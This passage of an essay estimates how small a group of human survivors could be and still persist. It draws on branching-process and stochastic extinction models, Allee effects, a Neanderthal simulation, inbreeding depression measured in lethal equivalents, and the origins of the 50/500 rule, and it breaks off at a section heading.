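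The figure of 2.7 probably comes from treating each family as isolated, so that a woman's daughters can breed only if she also has a son. If women have b children on average, a woman has an average of b/2 daughters, and the chance that she has at least one son is 1 − e^(−b/2). The product of these is the expected number of breeding daughters, which equals one when b is 2.70. That threshold would be right if people could mate only with their siblings, but in any larger group, daughters from a family without sons can find husbands in other families.

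Cuaresma and colleagues also assume that generations do not overlap, which is untrue of people. Even without that assumption, the higher figure does not hold. *Extinction conditions for a two-sex branching process with random mating* (Gordeev, Mota and Yarovaya, 2026) models people who can breed at many ages, with a risk of death at each. In this model, extinction is certain if women average less than one daughter over a lifetime even in the best conditions, and survival is possible if they average more than one even in the worst.

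Even when a group can survive, its chance of doing so may be very small, and two-sex models help estimate that chance. *Effects of Sexual Reproduction* (Alsmeyer, 2005) gives extinction probabilities for strictly monogamous couples who average 2.4 surviving children, well below 2.7. The descendants of a single couple die out 99.7% of the time. The risk falls to about 58% for ten couples, 11% for 20, and less than 0.1% for 40. If men can father children with several women, the risk for 20 women drops from 11% to about 0.07%. The choice of sex ratio for a refuge therefore depends partly on its marriage customs.

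If women averaged 2.1 surviving children, strict monogamy would threaten even a group of 200 adults. A hundred couples would have about 210 children who grow up, and by chance one sex would outnumber the other by about 12 on average. Only about 99 couples could form in the next generation, so the group would not grow. A group of 300 couples would grow, but by less than 2% per generation instead of 5%. Remarriage and age gaps between partners would recover some of the loss. At Cuaresma and colleagues' threshold of 2.7 surviving children per woman, the original hundred couples would be followed by about 128, a comfortable rate of growth for a group of this size. These averages count only children who live to become parents. If half of all children died young, women would need to average 4.2 births to have 2.1 survivors, and 5.4 to have 2.7.

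## Bad years, repeated disasters and the costs of low numbers

The branching process leaves out years that are bad for every family at once. A larger population protects much less against such years than against misfortunes that strike families independently.

### Why numbers do not average out a bad year

A population's growth in a given year is the average of what each person adds by having children or subtracts by dying. Let s be the standard deviation of one person's contribution, and ρ the correlation between the contributions of any two people. In a population of N, the variance of the yearly growth rate is then

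Var(r) = (s²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If ρ, the correlation between people's fortunes, is zero, fluctuations shrink with the square root of N, so a population 100 times as large fluctuates a tenth as much. A correlation of only 0.01 limits this reduction. A population of 10,000 then fluctuates about ten times as much as it would if people's fortunes were independent, and no population, however large, is steadier than 100 independent people would be.

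Hamilton and Walker (2025), in *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, applied this formula to 1,353 growth rates from censuses of 228 indigenous societies in Brazil. The scatter in growth rates fell with roughly the fourth root of population size instead of the square root. On their fitted line, the standard deviation of yearly growth is about 13% for societies of 100 people and 4% for societies of 10,000. If people's fates were independent, the figure for the larger societies would be 1.3%. They attribute the difference to shared land, harvests and diseases, and also to cooperation. Families that pool their food protect one another from individual bad luck, but also become more likely to do well or badly together.

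Part of this pattern may arise because the scatter is between societies, and some societies grow faster than others for lasting reasons, such as better land or a steady flow of immigrants. These differences need not shrink as societies get larger, even if people's fortunes within each one are independent. The real correlation could therefore be weaker than the fourth root implies.

### How much a larger population helps

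*Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande 1993) is the standard treatment. In Lande's model, a population grows at an average rate r until it reaches its carrying capacity, K, and counts as extinct when one individual remains. Lande calculated the average time to extinction, T, for a population that starts at K and faces only one of the three kinds of chance named in the title.

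With demographic stochasticity alone, when K is large,

T ≈ e^(a(K−1)) / (raK), where a = 2r/V₁

and V₁ is the variance between individuals in their yearly contribution to growth. With environmental stochasticity alone,

T ≈ 2K^c / (V_e c²), where c = 2r/V_e − 1

and V_e is the variance of the growth rate from year to year. For catastrophes that strike at random λ times a year and kill a fraction δ of the population, T rises in proportion to K^(β/ε). Here ε = −ln(1 − δ), and β is the solution of β/(e^β − 1) = λε/r.

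In the first formula, each extra place multiplies the expected time by nearly the same factor. In the other two it takes a doubling of capacity to do that. Suppose a group grows at 1% a year, with V₁ = 0.1 as an illustrative value. In bad-year conditions its growth rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (V_e = 0.01), and in catastrophe conditions half its members die about once a century. The exponent on K is then exactly 1 in both of those cases, and Lande's fuller formulas give these times:

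| Only source of chance | Average time to extinction, K = 50 | K = 100 | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual births and deaths | 200,000 years | 2.1 billion years | about 10,000-fold |
| Good and bad years | 9,000 years | 19,000 years | about twofold |
| Catastrophes | 15,000 years | 31,000 years | about twofold |

The last two rows depend heavily on the growth rate. If the group grew at 2% instead, the exponents would be 3 for bad years and about 2.7 for catastrophes, so doubling a large capacity would multiply the expected time by about eight for bad years and about six for catastrophes.

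The outcome is very different at a growth rate of 0.5%, because fluctuations that affect the whole population reduce its long-run growth. A population that halves one year and grows by 50% the next has an average yearly change of zero, but it has lost a quarter of its members. In Lande's model, the long-run growth rate is r − V_e/2 under environmental stochasticity and r − λε under catastrophes. When r is 0.5%, the long-run rate is zero under environmental stochasticity and slightly negative under catastrophes. When the long-run rate is negative, the expected time to extinction rises only with the logarithm of K, and in the catastrophe example each doubling of K adds about 360 years.

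A population of modest size can persist for a very long time in a changeable environment if its long-run growth rate is clearly positive. Several researchers before Lande, including Shaffer in 1987, thought that only enormous populations could last long in such conditions. Lande traced much of this pessimism to models that assumed a negative long-run growth rate without good reason. Whether catastrophes or bad years are the greater danger depends on how large and how frequent each is, although the earlier researchers had ranked catastrophes as the worst danger, bad years next and demographic chance last.

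A population with an average time to extinction of 9,000 years still has about a 10% chance of dying out in the first thousand. Meeting Shaffer's standard of a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 years requires an average of about 100,000 years, which takes a capacity of around 500 in the bad-year example.

Those 500 people also start at capacity, whereas the survivors of a catastrophe may be a small group on empty land. If there is no ceiling on their growth, the same model gives the chance of ever falling from N people to n as (n/N)^c. With c = 1, a group of 100 has a 10% chance of ever falling to ten, and a group of 500 has a 2% chance. If the group of 100 grew at 2% a year instead of 1%, its risk would drop from 10% to 0.1%.

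Real risks are probably higher than Lande's model predicts, because it leaves out age and sex and treats each year's conditions as independent of the last, which rules out decade-long droughts. Estimates of V_e are also likely to be too low. Tremblay (2026), in *Stochastic extinction*, notes that a population's measured variability keeps rising as the record lengthens and takes in rarer extremes.

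### How often disaster can strike

A population breaks even if its growth between disasters replaces the people lost. This happens when disasters come every ε/r years on average, where r is the annual growth rate and ε is the fall in the natural logarithm of population size from each disaster. Gurven and Davison cite an analysis of 117 epidemics that followed contact with outsiders in the Amazon region. On average, these epidemics killed about 30% of the people affected. Disasters of that size would cancel growth of 1% a year if they came every 36 years. The Ju/'hoansi, growing at 0.17% a year, would break even with one every 210 years, and a population growing at 3% would break even with one every 12 years.

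Gurven and Davison ran a more detailed version, with separate death rates for each age. Their most severe disasters, which raise child mortality fivefold and adult mortality twentyfold for a year, would have to strike about every 21 years to stop the average forager population from growing. Ordinary good and bad years would stop growth only if birth and death rates varied 12 to 52 times as much as they do between the ten societies studied. Foragers soften ordinary bad years by sharing food, trading, eating many different things and storing a little. A drought that they would get through could be a disaster for survivors of a global catastrophe, who might have nobody to trade with and might not know which wild plants to eat.

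Local groups nevertheless die out often. Gurven and Davison cite simulations in which a hunter-gatherer band lasts 533 years on average, and local populations also disappear every few hundred years in a separate model by Hamilton and Walker. Humanity survived these losses because neighbours moved into the empty land, but a lone remnant would have no neighbours to replace it.

### What a group loses by being small

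An Allee effect is a drop in reproduction or survival that occurs because a population is small or sparse. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a study of polar bears, distinguishes weak effects, which slow growth at low numbers but leave it positive, from strong ones, which make a population shrink once it falls below a threshold. Only a strong effect makes a small group decline without bad luck.

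The most obvious shortage in a small population is of marriage partners. White (2017), in *A Model-Based Analysis of the Minimum Size of Demographically-Viable Hunter-Gatherer Populations*, simulated marriages, births and deaths under various marriage rules, with 5,000 runs for most settings. Under monogamy and a ban on marrying close relatives, populations of 40 to 60 survived for 400 years in 95% of runs. When White also split the population into eight divisions and allowed marriage only within each, the same survival rate required 130 or 140 people. Women then married about two and a half years later, and births per woman fell from 4.1 to 3.6 under the mildest mortality. Allowing men several wives reduced the number of people needed.

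In White's model, anyone can meet anyone else. In an earlier simulation by the archaeologist Martin Wobst, people lived in bands of 25 spread across a landscape and searched outwards for a spouse, and he estimated a minimum population of 175 to 475 people. Survivors who married only within their religion or nationality would create divisions like those in White's model, and scattered survivors would also have to search for a spouse across distance, as in Wobst's.

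Humans also depend on one another for food and childcare. If each hunter brings home large game on one day in five, ten hunters who share their catch all fail on 11% of days, but three hunters all fail on 51%. Parents with several young children often eat more than they produce and rely on surplus food from grandparents, older children or other households. A small group has fewer households with food to spare. It is also less likely to include someone with a rare skill. If one adult in a hundred can deliver a breech baby or forge a tool, a group of 50 adults has a 39% chance of including such a person, compared with 99% for a group of 500.

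These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence that they slow human growth is mixed. In the Brazilian censuses, average growth was about 3% a year at every population size. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) found that societies that survived contact fell to a median low of 108 people, and most were growing again within ten years. The median growth rate afterwards was about 4% a year. A few societies apparently recovered from fewer than ten people.

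That regrowth is evidence against a strong Allee threshold in the hundreds, but it comes only from societies that survived, and about three-quarters of Brazil's known societies did not. Some of the regrowth also came from immigration or the merging of groups, which would not be possible for the last people on Earth.

In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used satellite images to track the gardens of eight groups without peaceful outside contact. Only one, of about 400 people, was both large and clearly growing, while the other seven probably had fewer than 120 people each. Low numbers may not explain this poor outlook, since loggers, miners and drug traffickers threaten many of these groups. A later study, *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, reports a more hopeful trend.

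### A test on simulated Neanderthals

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) made the most direct attempt to combine these effects in a human population, in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*. They asked whether Neanderthals, whose genomes suggest small and isolated populations, could have died out without pressure from climate or competitors. To avoid assuming that Neanderthals were inferior, the researchers used birth and death rates from modern hunter-gatherers and standard human life tables. The results therefore apply to human survivors at least as well as to Neanderthals.

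They built two models. The first is a matrix of women's yearly survival and number of daughters at each age. Multiplying the population by this matrix gives the next year's population. Without inbreeding or an Allee effect, the modelled population grew by 0.8% a year. The second model used VORTEX, a program that conservation biologists use for population viability analysis (PVA), which estimates the risk of extinction by simulating births, deaths and chance events. VORTEX tracks each individual and randomly determines who breeds, who dies and the sex of each newborn.

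Vaesen and colleagues started VORTEX with 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people and ran it for 10,000 simulated years, ten times per setting. For each starting size they looked for the weakest inbreeding depression that ended at least one run in extinction, and the weakest that ended all ten. They then did the same for the Allee effect.

Inbreeding alone threatened only the groups of 50, at any strength within the range measured in people. The Allee effect was far more dangerous. They modelled it as a fall in the share of women who breed in a given year:

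share breeding = p₀ × N/(N + A)

Here p₀ is the share breeding in a large population, set at about a third, or one birth every three years. A is the population size at which that share falls to half of p₀. For 1,000 people, all ten runs ended in extinction when A was 301, which lowers the share breeding to about a quarter, or one birth every four years. At least one run in ten failed when A was 200, or one birth every 3.6 years. Adding inbreeding at the highest human estimate made groups of 50 and 100 more fragile but had no effect on groups of 500.

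A rise in birth intervals from three years to four would stay within the range for living hunter-gatherers, which Vaesen and colleagues stress is 2.3 to 5.4 years. But that range does not show that low numbers would lengthen the intervals. Nobody has measured A for humans, and the study instead calculated the value that extinction would require.

That value looks too high for a group of 1,000. If A were 301, women in a group of 100 would give birth only once every 12 years, but Brazilian societies that had fallen to about that size were growing by up to 4% a year. In White's model, eight marriage divisions cut births by only about 13%, half the reduction required for Vaesen and colleagues' result, though the model ignores distance. A much lower value of A would be enough to endanger a group of 100, and the evidence against it is weaker.

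The result also depends on how slowly the simulated population was already growing. A quarter fewer births lowers yearly growth by about one percentage point, which turns the simulated population's 0.8% growth into a 0.2% decline. The Hadza, who grow by 1.38% a year, would still grow after the same loss of births. A population growing at 3% a year, the average in the Brazilian censuses, would shrink only if births fell by more than half.

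Ten runs are too few to measure moderate risks. If none ends in extinction, the true chance of extinction could still be as high as 26%. Vaesen and colleagues also capped the population at 5,000 in the runs with inbreeding, because larger simulations were slow. Over 10,000 years, the cap adds inbreeding that a population spreading over empty land would avoid, although a sealed refuge would probably hold fewer than 5,000 people. Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. Its Allee effect lowers births but not survival, and it includes no bad years.

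In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) included yearly variation in 10,000 simulations that began with 35,000 Neanderthal women in three regions. A 2.7% cut in the fertility of the youngest mothers raised the chance of extinction from 26% to 53%, and an 8% cut raised it to 93%. However, the population's average growth rate was zero before any cut, so it had no growth to offset the lost births. They also counted the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000, so their model cannot show whether a smaller remnant would recover.

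## Inbreeding and what it costs in human survival

Inbreeding depression is the loss of survival or fertility that inbreeding causes, and anyone simulating a small population has to choose its strength in advance. In their Neanderthal study, Vaesen and colleagues used human estimates of 0.58 to 3.2 on the standard scale and applied them only to deaths in infancy. The true strength, including any effect on fertility, determines whether a group that stays small for centuries grows more slowly or starts to shrink.

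### How harmful genes come together

Nearly everyone carries a few harmful recessive genes. A single copy does little or no damage, because the normal copy from the other parent is enough. A child who inherits harmful copies of the same gene from both parents may die young, fall ill or be infertile. This seldom happens when the parents are unrelated, because they usually carry different harmful genes, but first cousins may both have inherited the same one from a shared grandparent.

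If a fraction q of the copies of a gene in the population are harmful, a child with inbreeding coefficient F has a double dose with probability

q² + Fq(1 − q)

When the frequency of a harmful recessive variant (q) is 1 in 100, the risk of disease is 1 in 10,000 for a child of unrelated parents and about 7 in 10,000 for a child of first cousins, whose inbreeding coefficient (F) is 0.0625. When q is 1 in 1,000, the cousins' child has 63 times the usual risk, but that is still only about 6 in 100,000. *The Abundance of Harmful Rare Homozygous Variants in Children of Consanguineous Parents* (2025) predicts that children of related parents have 2 to 20 times the usual risk of recessive diseases from rare genes. These multiples apply to very small risks, so they are of little use for judging a population's prospects without a total for the harm from all such genes.

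### Lethal equivalents

In 1956 the geneticists Newton Morton, James Crow and Hermann Muller published a way to estimate that total without identifying any of the genes:

S = S₀ × e^(−BF)

Here S is the share of children who survive to a given age, S₀ is the share who would survive without inbreeding, and B is the inbreeding load. Suppose a harmful gene has frequency q and kills a fraction s of the children who have two copies. With probability F, a child's two copies descend from the same ancestral copy, and with probability q that copy is harmful. The gene therefore adds about Fqs to the child's risk of death. If the genes act independently, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the terms (1 − Fqs), which is close to e^(−BF), where B is the sum of qs over all the genes. *Nonequivalent lethal equivalents* (Nietlisbach, Muff and colleagues, 2018) gives the full expression,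 which subtracts the deaths that these genes cause even without inbreeding.

The unit of B is the lethal equivalent, a set of harmful genes that would cause one death on average if inherited in double dose. One gene that always kills counts as one lethal equivalent, and two genes that each kill half the time together count as one.

Some researchers quote lethal equivalents per gamete (an egg or sperm) and others per person, which doubles the number because a person has two sets of genes. The formula needs the figure per gamete, because a child with F = 1 would have two identical copies of one gamete's genes, and so only that gamete's harmful genes. An estimate of 1.4 lethal equivalents per person therefore means B = 0.7, and putting 1.4 into the formula would roughly double the predicted loss.

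### Deaths among the children of first cousins

Most human estimates come from first cousins, because marriages between them are common enough to study in large numbers. *The existence of species rests on a metastable equilibrium*, a 2011 essay, describes a 1994 analysis of 23 studies that found about 4% more of the cousins' children died between six months of gestation and age ten. *Consanguinity and reproductive health among Arabs* (2009) cites a later analysis of more than 600,000 pregnancies and births that put the excess at 4.4%, while *Do consanguineous parents of a child affected by an autosomal recessive disease* (2010) uses 3.5%. Dividing the last two figures by 0.0625 gives a B of 0.56 to 0.70, or 1.1 to 1.4 lethal equivalents per person.

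Older records help to show whether the cost was higher before modern medicine. Memorial University's *Inbreeding Depression in Humans* lists death rates for several groups of children, from which the formula gives B:

| Children | Deaths, parents first cousins | Deaths, parents unrelated | Implied B |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, under 20, 18th–19th centuries | 17% | 12% | 0.94 |
| United States, under 10, 1920–1956 | 8.1% | 2.4% | 0.96 |
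| France, under 1, 1919–1950 | 9.3% | 3.9% | 0.93 |
| France, children, 1919–1950 | 14% | 10% | 0.73 |

The death rate among children of unrelated parents varies fivefold in this table, but B stays between 0.7 and 1, as the model predicts if hardship and harmful genes cause deaths independently. This suggests that losing modern medicine would not raise B in humans severalfold, although four comparisons covering different ages are limited evidence.

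All these estimates could be wrong if cousins who marry differ from other couples in ways that affect their children. In some societies, cousin couples are poorer and less educated, marry younger and have children closer together, all of which can raise child mortality. In others, marriage within the family keeps property together, which could bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Where families have married their cousins for generations, children are also more inbred than a short family tree suggests, so a calculation that uses F = 0.0625 understates their inbreeding and overestimates B.

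Small, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Mortality, morbidity and educational outcomes in children of consanguineous parents*, tested the effect of poverty by following 13,727 children in the English city of Bradford to the age of ten. The mothers in first-cousin families had less education, and about half of these families received means-tested benefits, compared with 37% of families with unrelated parents. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results. The odds of death were 2.8 times as high for children of first cousins as for children of unrelated parents, and the effect was similar among families of Pakistani heritage alone.

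The Bradford children also had modern hospitals, and few of them died. The adjusted death rates were 1.28% for first cousins' children and 0.21% for children of unrelated parents. This sixfold difference does not fit an odds ratio of 2.8. Applying the odds ratio to the cohort's overall death rate gives about 2.4% and 0.9%. Either way, the excess is 1 to 1.5 percentage points, well below the 3.5 to 4.4 points in the international surveys. Some of the remaining harm appeared as illness. First cousins' children had 61% more prescriptions and more than twice as many hospital outpatient appointments, and were more often diagnosed with learning difficulties. Without treatment, some of these children would presumably have died.

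A 2026 study from a much poorer country, *Survival disparities and competing mortality risks in offspring of consanguineous marriages*, reports that first cousins' children in Yemen died at 2.8 times the rate of children whose parents were unrelated. For inherited blood disorders, the ratio was 4.7. The analysis adjusts for the severity of each child's disorder, which suggests that all the children were already ill, so these ratios cannot measure the excess mortality across all births.

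### Counting lethal genes in the Hutterites

Gao, Waggoner and colleagues (2015), in *An Estimate of the Average Number of Recessive Lethal Mutations*, studied Hutterites in South Dakota without comparing families. Hutterites own their property in common, so differences in wealth between households do not distort the results. A family tree of 13 generations connects 1,642 living members to 64 founders, and doctors have recorded nearly all the serious genetic diseases in the community since the 1950s.

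The researchers gave one founder an imaginary lethal recessive gene and simulated its passage down the family tree, repeating this 5,000 times for each founder. By 1950 the gene had disappeared in 57% of the runs. In 8.1%, at least one person born after 1950 had two copies. Three such diseases had actually appeared in the family tree, so the founders carried an estimated 3/0.081, or 37, lethal genes, which is 0.58 per founder. Because the estimate rests on only three diseases, its range of uncertainty is wide, from 0.2 to 1.7 per founder.

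Gao and colleagues counted a disease as lethal if, untreated, it would kill before reproductive age or completely prevent reproduction. Cystic fibrosis qualifies even though many patients now live to adulthood. The estimate therefore describes conditions without medicine, but it leaves out the many genes that only raise the risk of death. It predicts about 1.8% additional deaths among the children of first cousins, roughly half of what the surveys found. The omitted genes could account for the rest.

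None of these figures includes embryos lost early in pregnancy. Surveys have found little or no effect of parents' relatedness on losses after 28 weeks, but most embryos with two copies of a lethal mutation probably die much earlier, often before the woman knows she is pregnant. In mouse experiments, 40% to 50% of the mutations that disable a gene cause death before birth when an animal inherits two copies. Gao and colleagues estimate that, if people are similar, each person carries one or two recessive lethal mutations, including those that kill before birth. In *Genetic and reproductive consequences of consanguineous marriage in Bangladesh* (2020), first cousins had 43% higher odds of a miscarriage or induced abortion than unrelated couples, but the study counted the two together.

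Early pregnancy losses matter less to a population than the deaths of children, because a woman can conceive again within months. Couples can also partly make up for children's deaths by having more children. Related couples in Arab countries tend to have more births than others, and may end up with as many living children. But women who are already having as many children as they can cannot have more to replace those who die. Having more children also may not lead to more grandchildren. The 2011 essay describes Icelandic records covering 200 years, in which closely related couples had at least as many children as others, but more of those children died early or never reproduced. Couples who were third or fourth cousins had the most grandchildren.

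### Effects on fertility and health

Inbred people who survive childhood may still have fewer children. Clark, Okada and colleagues (2019) tested this in 1.4 million people in *Associations of autozygosity with a broad range of human phenotypes*. They estimated each person's inbreeding (F) without a family tree, using the share of the genome made up of long stretches where the person's two copies of DNA match. Such a match usually means that both copies came from a single ancestor.

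Higher inbreeding was associated with apparently harmful changes in 32 of 100 traits, including height, grip strength, hearing and overall health. People as inbred as the child of first cousins had 0.10 fewer children on average, and their odds of having any children were 35% lower. (The paper's abstract reports a 55% decrease, but that figure appears to be the increase in the odds of being childless.) Among people who did become parents, inbreeding made no difference to the number of children. The most inbred people, with an inbreeding coefficient (F) above 0.18, were 3.4 cm shorter than people with no measurable inbreeding and about three times as likely to be childless.

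Clark and colleagues checked whether family background could explain these results. Brothers and sisters share parents and usually a home, but by chance one inherits more matching DNA than another. Comparing siblings gave effects averaging 78% of those in the whole sample, as did a separate analysis of 7,153 adopted people. Both estimates are imprecise, but they indicate that most of the effect is genetic. The fertility result is harder to apply to survivors, because nearly all the participants could use contraception. More inbred people also started having sex later and had fewer partners, which might matter less in a community where almost everyone married young. But they also reported infertility more often, though this result narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance.

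### Ten generations at an effective size of 50

A refuge that stayed at an effective size of 50 for ten generations would reach an F of about 0.096. The predicted reduction in survival depends on the estimate of lethal equivalents used. The last column of the table uses the earlier relation between daughters and growth. If inbreeding multiplies the number of surviving daughters by e^(−BF), it lowers yearly growth by BF/T, where T is 28 years.

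| What the estimate measures | Lethal equivalents per person | Loss at F = 0.096 | Cut in yearly growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lethal genes, Hutterites | 0.58 | 3% | 0.1 |
| Deaths to about age ten, first cousins' children | 1.4 | 6% | 0.2 |
| Survival, captive mammals | 4.6 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Survival to maturity, wild vertebrates | 7 | 28% | 1.2 |
| Survival and reproduction, wild mammals and birds | 12 | 44% | 2.0 |

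The figure of 12, from O'Grady, Brook and colleagues (2006), *Realistic levels of inbreeding depression strongly affect extinction risk in wild populations*, combines effects across the whole life cycle. The human figure of 1.4 covers only deaths between late pregnancy and about the age of ten, so it doesn't count someone who survives childhood but has no children as a loss, as the animal figure would. The averages for captive mammals and wild vertebrates, both from Nietlisbach and colleagues, cover survival alone, so they are more comparable with 1.4. On that basis, the same inbreeding reduces survival about five times as much in wild animals as in people.

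Clark and colleagues' fertility result can be used to make a rough estimate of inbreeding's effect over the whole human life cycle. If people average two children, losing 0.10 of a child at F = 0.0625 corresponds to a B of about 0.8. Adding 0.7 for childhood deaths gives 1.5, or three lethal equivalents per person. Using the older death rates raises the total to between three and four. At F = 0.096, the loss over the whole life cycle would be 13% to 17%, and yearly growth would fall by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. A population growing at 1.38% a year, like the Hadza, would keep growing, but one growing at 0.17%, like the Ju/'hoansi, would start to shrink, even if only childhood deaths were counted.

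The true harm to survivors would probably be greater. Harsh conditions seem to make inbreeding more harmful in some wild mammals. *Inbreeding Depression in Wild Mammals*, a 2026 review, cites a study of Soay sheep in which a rise of 0.1 in F cut a lamb's odds of survival by 60%. If half the lambs would otherwise survive, such a rise would leave only 29% alive. Infectious disease would also kill more people once drugs ran out, and inbred people may be more vulnerable to it. *Consanguinity and susceptibility to infectious diseases in humans* (2009) compared patients with unaffected people in three populations where relatives often marry. The patients were more inbred in two of the three populations, but not among people with leprosy in India.

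Yet 12 looks too high as a central estimate for people. Even in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when children faced infections without antibiotics, death rates imply a B below 1. Human parents and neighbours also feed and nurse weak children, while equally weak lambs in a flock would die. The animal averages are also uncertain. Among the wild populations that Nietlisbach and colleagues list, estimates per gamete for survival to about maturity range from zero in one Galápagos finch to 7.5 in the collared flycatcher, the latter based on only 22 inbred pairings. They also warn that a popular statistical method gives inflated results that vary with the general death rate, which means many published figures are not comparable.

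Three or four lethal equivalents per person is therefore a reasonable working estimate for survivors without medicine, with 12 as a severe test. Even 12 is much less worrying if the group grows quickly. In the earlier example of a refuge that doubled every generation, F levelled off near 0.02, which would reduce survival by about 11% with 12 lethal equivalents and by 3% or 4% with the working estimate.

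In O'Grady and colleagues' simulations, 12 lethal equivalents shortened the median time to extinction by 37%, and the reduction was about the same whether the environment could support 100, 500 or 2,000 animals. Two things could explain why inbreeding alone endangered only groups of 50 in the Neanderthal study. The animal estimate is almost four times the highest human figure in that study, and a population already heading for extinction becomes very small on the way, however large it was to begin with.

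### Marriage rules and background inbreeding

Background inbreeding builds up in any small closed population as everyone becomes related, even if the group forbids marriages between siblings or cousins. Clark and colleagues found that average inbreeding is high among the Amish and the Hutterites, even though they often avoid marrying known relatives.

The two sources of inbreeding add together. In the refuge with a background F of 0.096, a child of first cousins would have an F of about 0.15. Avoiding the marriage would raise that child's chance of survival by about 4% on the estimate from childhood deaths, which is worthwhile for the family, but the group would benefit much less. If a tenth of all children had first-cousin parents, ending such marriages would lower the group's average F by only about 0.006. A strict ban could harm a very small group if it left some people with nobody to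 marry. Background inbreeding builds up more slowly only if the group grows, takes in new members or spreads its births more evenly among families.

The effects of inbreeding tend to concentrate in a few diseases. Most of the founders' harmful genes disappear by chance, but some of those that remain become common. About 7% of the Hutterites studied by Gao and colleagues carry a gene for a severe intellectual disability that researchers have found in no other population. If only one of the 64 founders carried it, the share of carriers has more than quadrupled. At a 7% carrier rate, if people choose spouses without regard to the gene, about 1 child in 800 will inherit two copies, even if no couple knows they are related.

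Background inbreeding might do less damage than close-kin marriage at the same F. DNA that matches because of a distant shared ancestor has passed through more generations, giving natural selection more time to remove the most harmful recessive genes, a process called purging. *Q&A*, a 2025 introduction to inbreeding in conservation, says that the long matching stretches left by recent shared ancestors tend to carry more harmful genes. However, Clark and colleagues found that short and long stretches had similar effects on people per unit of length. *Runs of Homozygosity Predict Inbreeding Depression Across Taxa* (Clarke, Taylor and Manseau, 2026), a review of 44 studies, found substantial harm even in animal populations that had been small for a long time, so people in a refuge could not rely on purging to protect them.

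## Long-term genetic loss and the 50/500 rule

Genetic drift eliminates some gene versions from a small, closed group, which leaves later generations less able to adapt to new conditions. This damage is slower than that of inbreeding, which harms the group's living members. Under the 50/500 rule, which conservation biologists often use to sum up the two dangers, an isolated population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid serious inbreeding depression in the short term and at least 500 to keep its ability to adapt in the long term.

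### Which gene versions disappear

Fifty randomly chosen breeders pass on 99% of their source population's heterozygosity, but they may lack many of its rare gene versions. If a version makes up a fraction p of all copies of the gene, the chance that N founders carry none of it is

(1 − p)^(2N)

because all 2N copies must be of another kind. For p = 0.01 and N = 50 this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A version at 10% would be missing only about three times in 100,000.

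Each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's gene copies, so rare versions can be lost every time. If the group stays at 50 breeders for ten more generations, the chance that it has lost a version with a 1% frequency in the original population rises to about 85%. If the group instead doubles every generation, the chance levels off near 45%, because each surviving copy soon has many duplicates.

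A long bottleneck reduces heterozygosity more than a deep but brief one. A crash to a single couple removes only 25% of it in one generation, while a group that stays at an effective size of 50 loses a third in 40 generations (about 1,100 years) and nearly two-thirds in 100 generations.

Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024) point out in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* that a very deep crash removes more rare gene versions than the drop in heterozygosity suggests. One generation at five people and ten generations at 50 each remove about 10% of heterozygosity, but a gene version with a frequency of 5% has about a 60% chance of disappearing in the first case and about 40% in the second. They cite an experiment that put fruit flies through either brief, severe bottlenecks or long, mild ones, with an effective size of 100 in both. After 57 generations,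 heterozygosity was similar, but the flies from the severe bottlenecks had fewer gene versions.

A group can also carry more gene versions than its effective size suggests. A group of 99 women and one man has an effective size of about 4, the same as two women and two men, but it starts with far more gene versions. Extra founders are therefore useful even when they barely raise the effective size.

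Losing a rare version of a gene often does no harm, and losing many of them is beneficial. Immune genes are an important exception. The MHC genes, which help the body recognise infections, come in many versions, and a pathogen that escapes detection in carriers of one version may be detected in others. Allendorf and colleagues describe a study of 50 breeding pairs of Magellanic penguins that found 45 versions of a single MHC gene. If all 45 were equally common, 50 founders chosen at random would carry about 40 of them, ten founders about 16, and one couple at most four.

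Without drugs, survivors who shared the same immune weaknesses would be in danger if the disease returned or a new one appeared. A study of tropical trees, cited by Allendorf and colleagues, provides some evidence that such shared weaknesses matter in nature. Smaller and more isolated populations had fewer versions of their disease-resistance genes, weaker immune responses and more disease.

### Where the 50 and the 500 came from

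The geneticist Ian Franklin proposed both numbers in 1980. Jamieson and Allendorf, in *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?* (2012), trace the 50 to animal breeders, who had found that selecting the best animals could not offset inbreeding depression once the inbreeding coefficient (F) rose by 2% to 3% per generation. Franklin set the limit at 1% to allow for greater harm in the wild. Since F rises by 1/(2Ne) per generation, where Ne is the effective population size, this limit requires an Ne of at least 50.

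Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) write in *Genetics in conservation management* that Franklin had about five generations in mind. That is roughly 140 years for people. A far more lenient rule of thumb from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, is that a fish stock keeps fairly high fitness for about as many generations as its effective size. For people at Ne = 50, that would mean 50 generations, after which F would be about 0.4. With three or four lethal equivalents per person, survival and fertility combined would then be 45% to 55% lower, unless purging had removed some of the harmful genes.

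Franklin's 500 concerns traits that many genes influence, such as height. Additive genetic variance (VA) is the part of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on predictably to their children. The larger it is, the faster natural selection can change the trait. Drift removes VA/(2Ne) of it each generation, while new mutations add an amount called Vm. The two are in balance when

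Ne = VA/(2Vm)

Franklin based his mutation rate on the number of bristles on fruit flies' abdomens. CSHL Press's textbook note *Consequences of Small Population Size* puts Vm at 0.001 VE or more, where VE is environmental variation. If genes and environment contribute equally to variation (VA = VE), the formula gives Ne = 1/(2 × 0.001) = 500.

A smaller population also reaches a balance, but with less genetic variation. At an effective size of 50, VA would eventually settle at a tenth of VE, and genes would account for about 9% of the total variation instead of 50%. VA would take about 1,900 years to fall halfway to that level.

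### Harmful mutations and the case for 5,000

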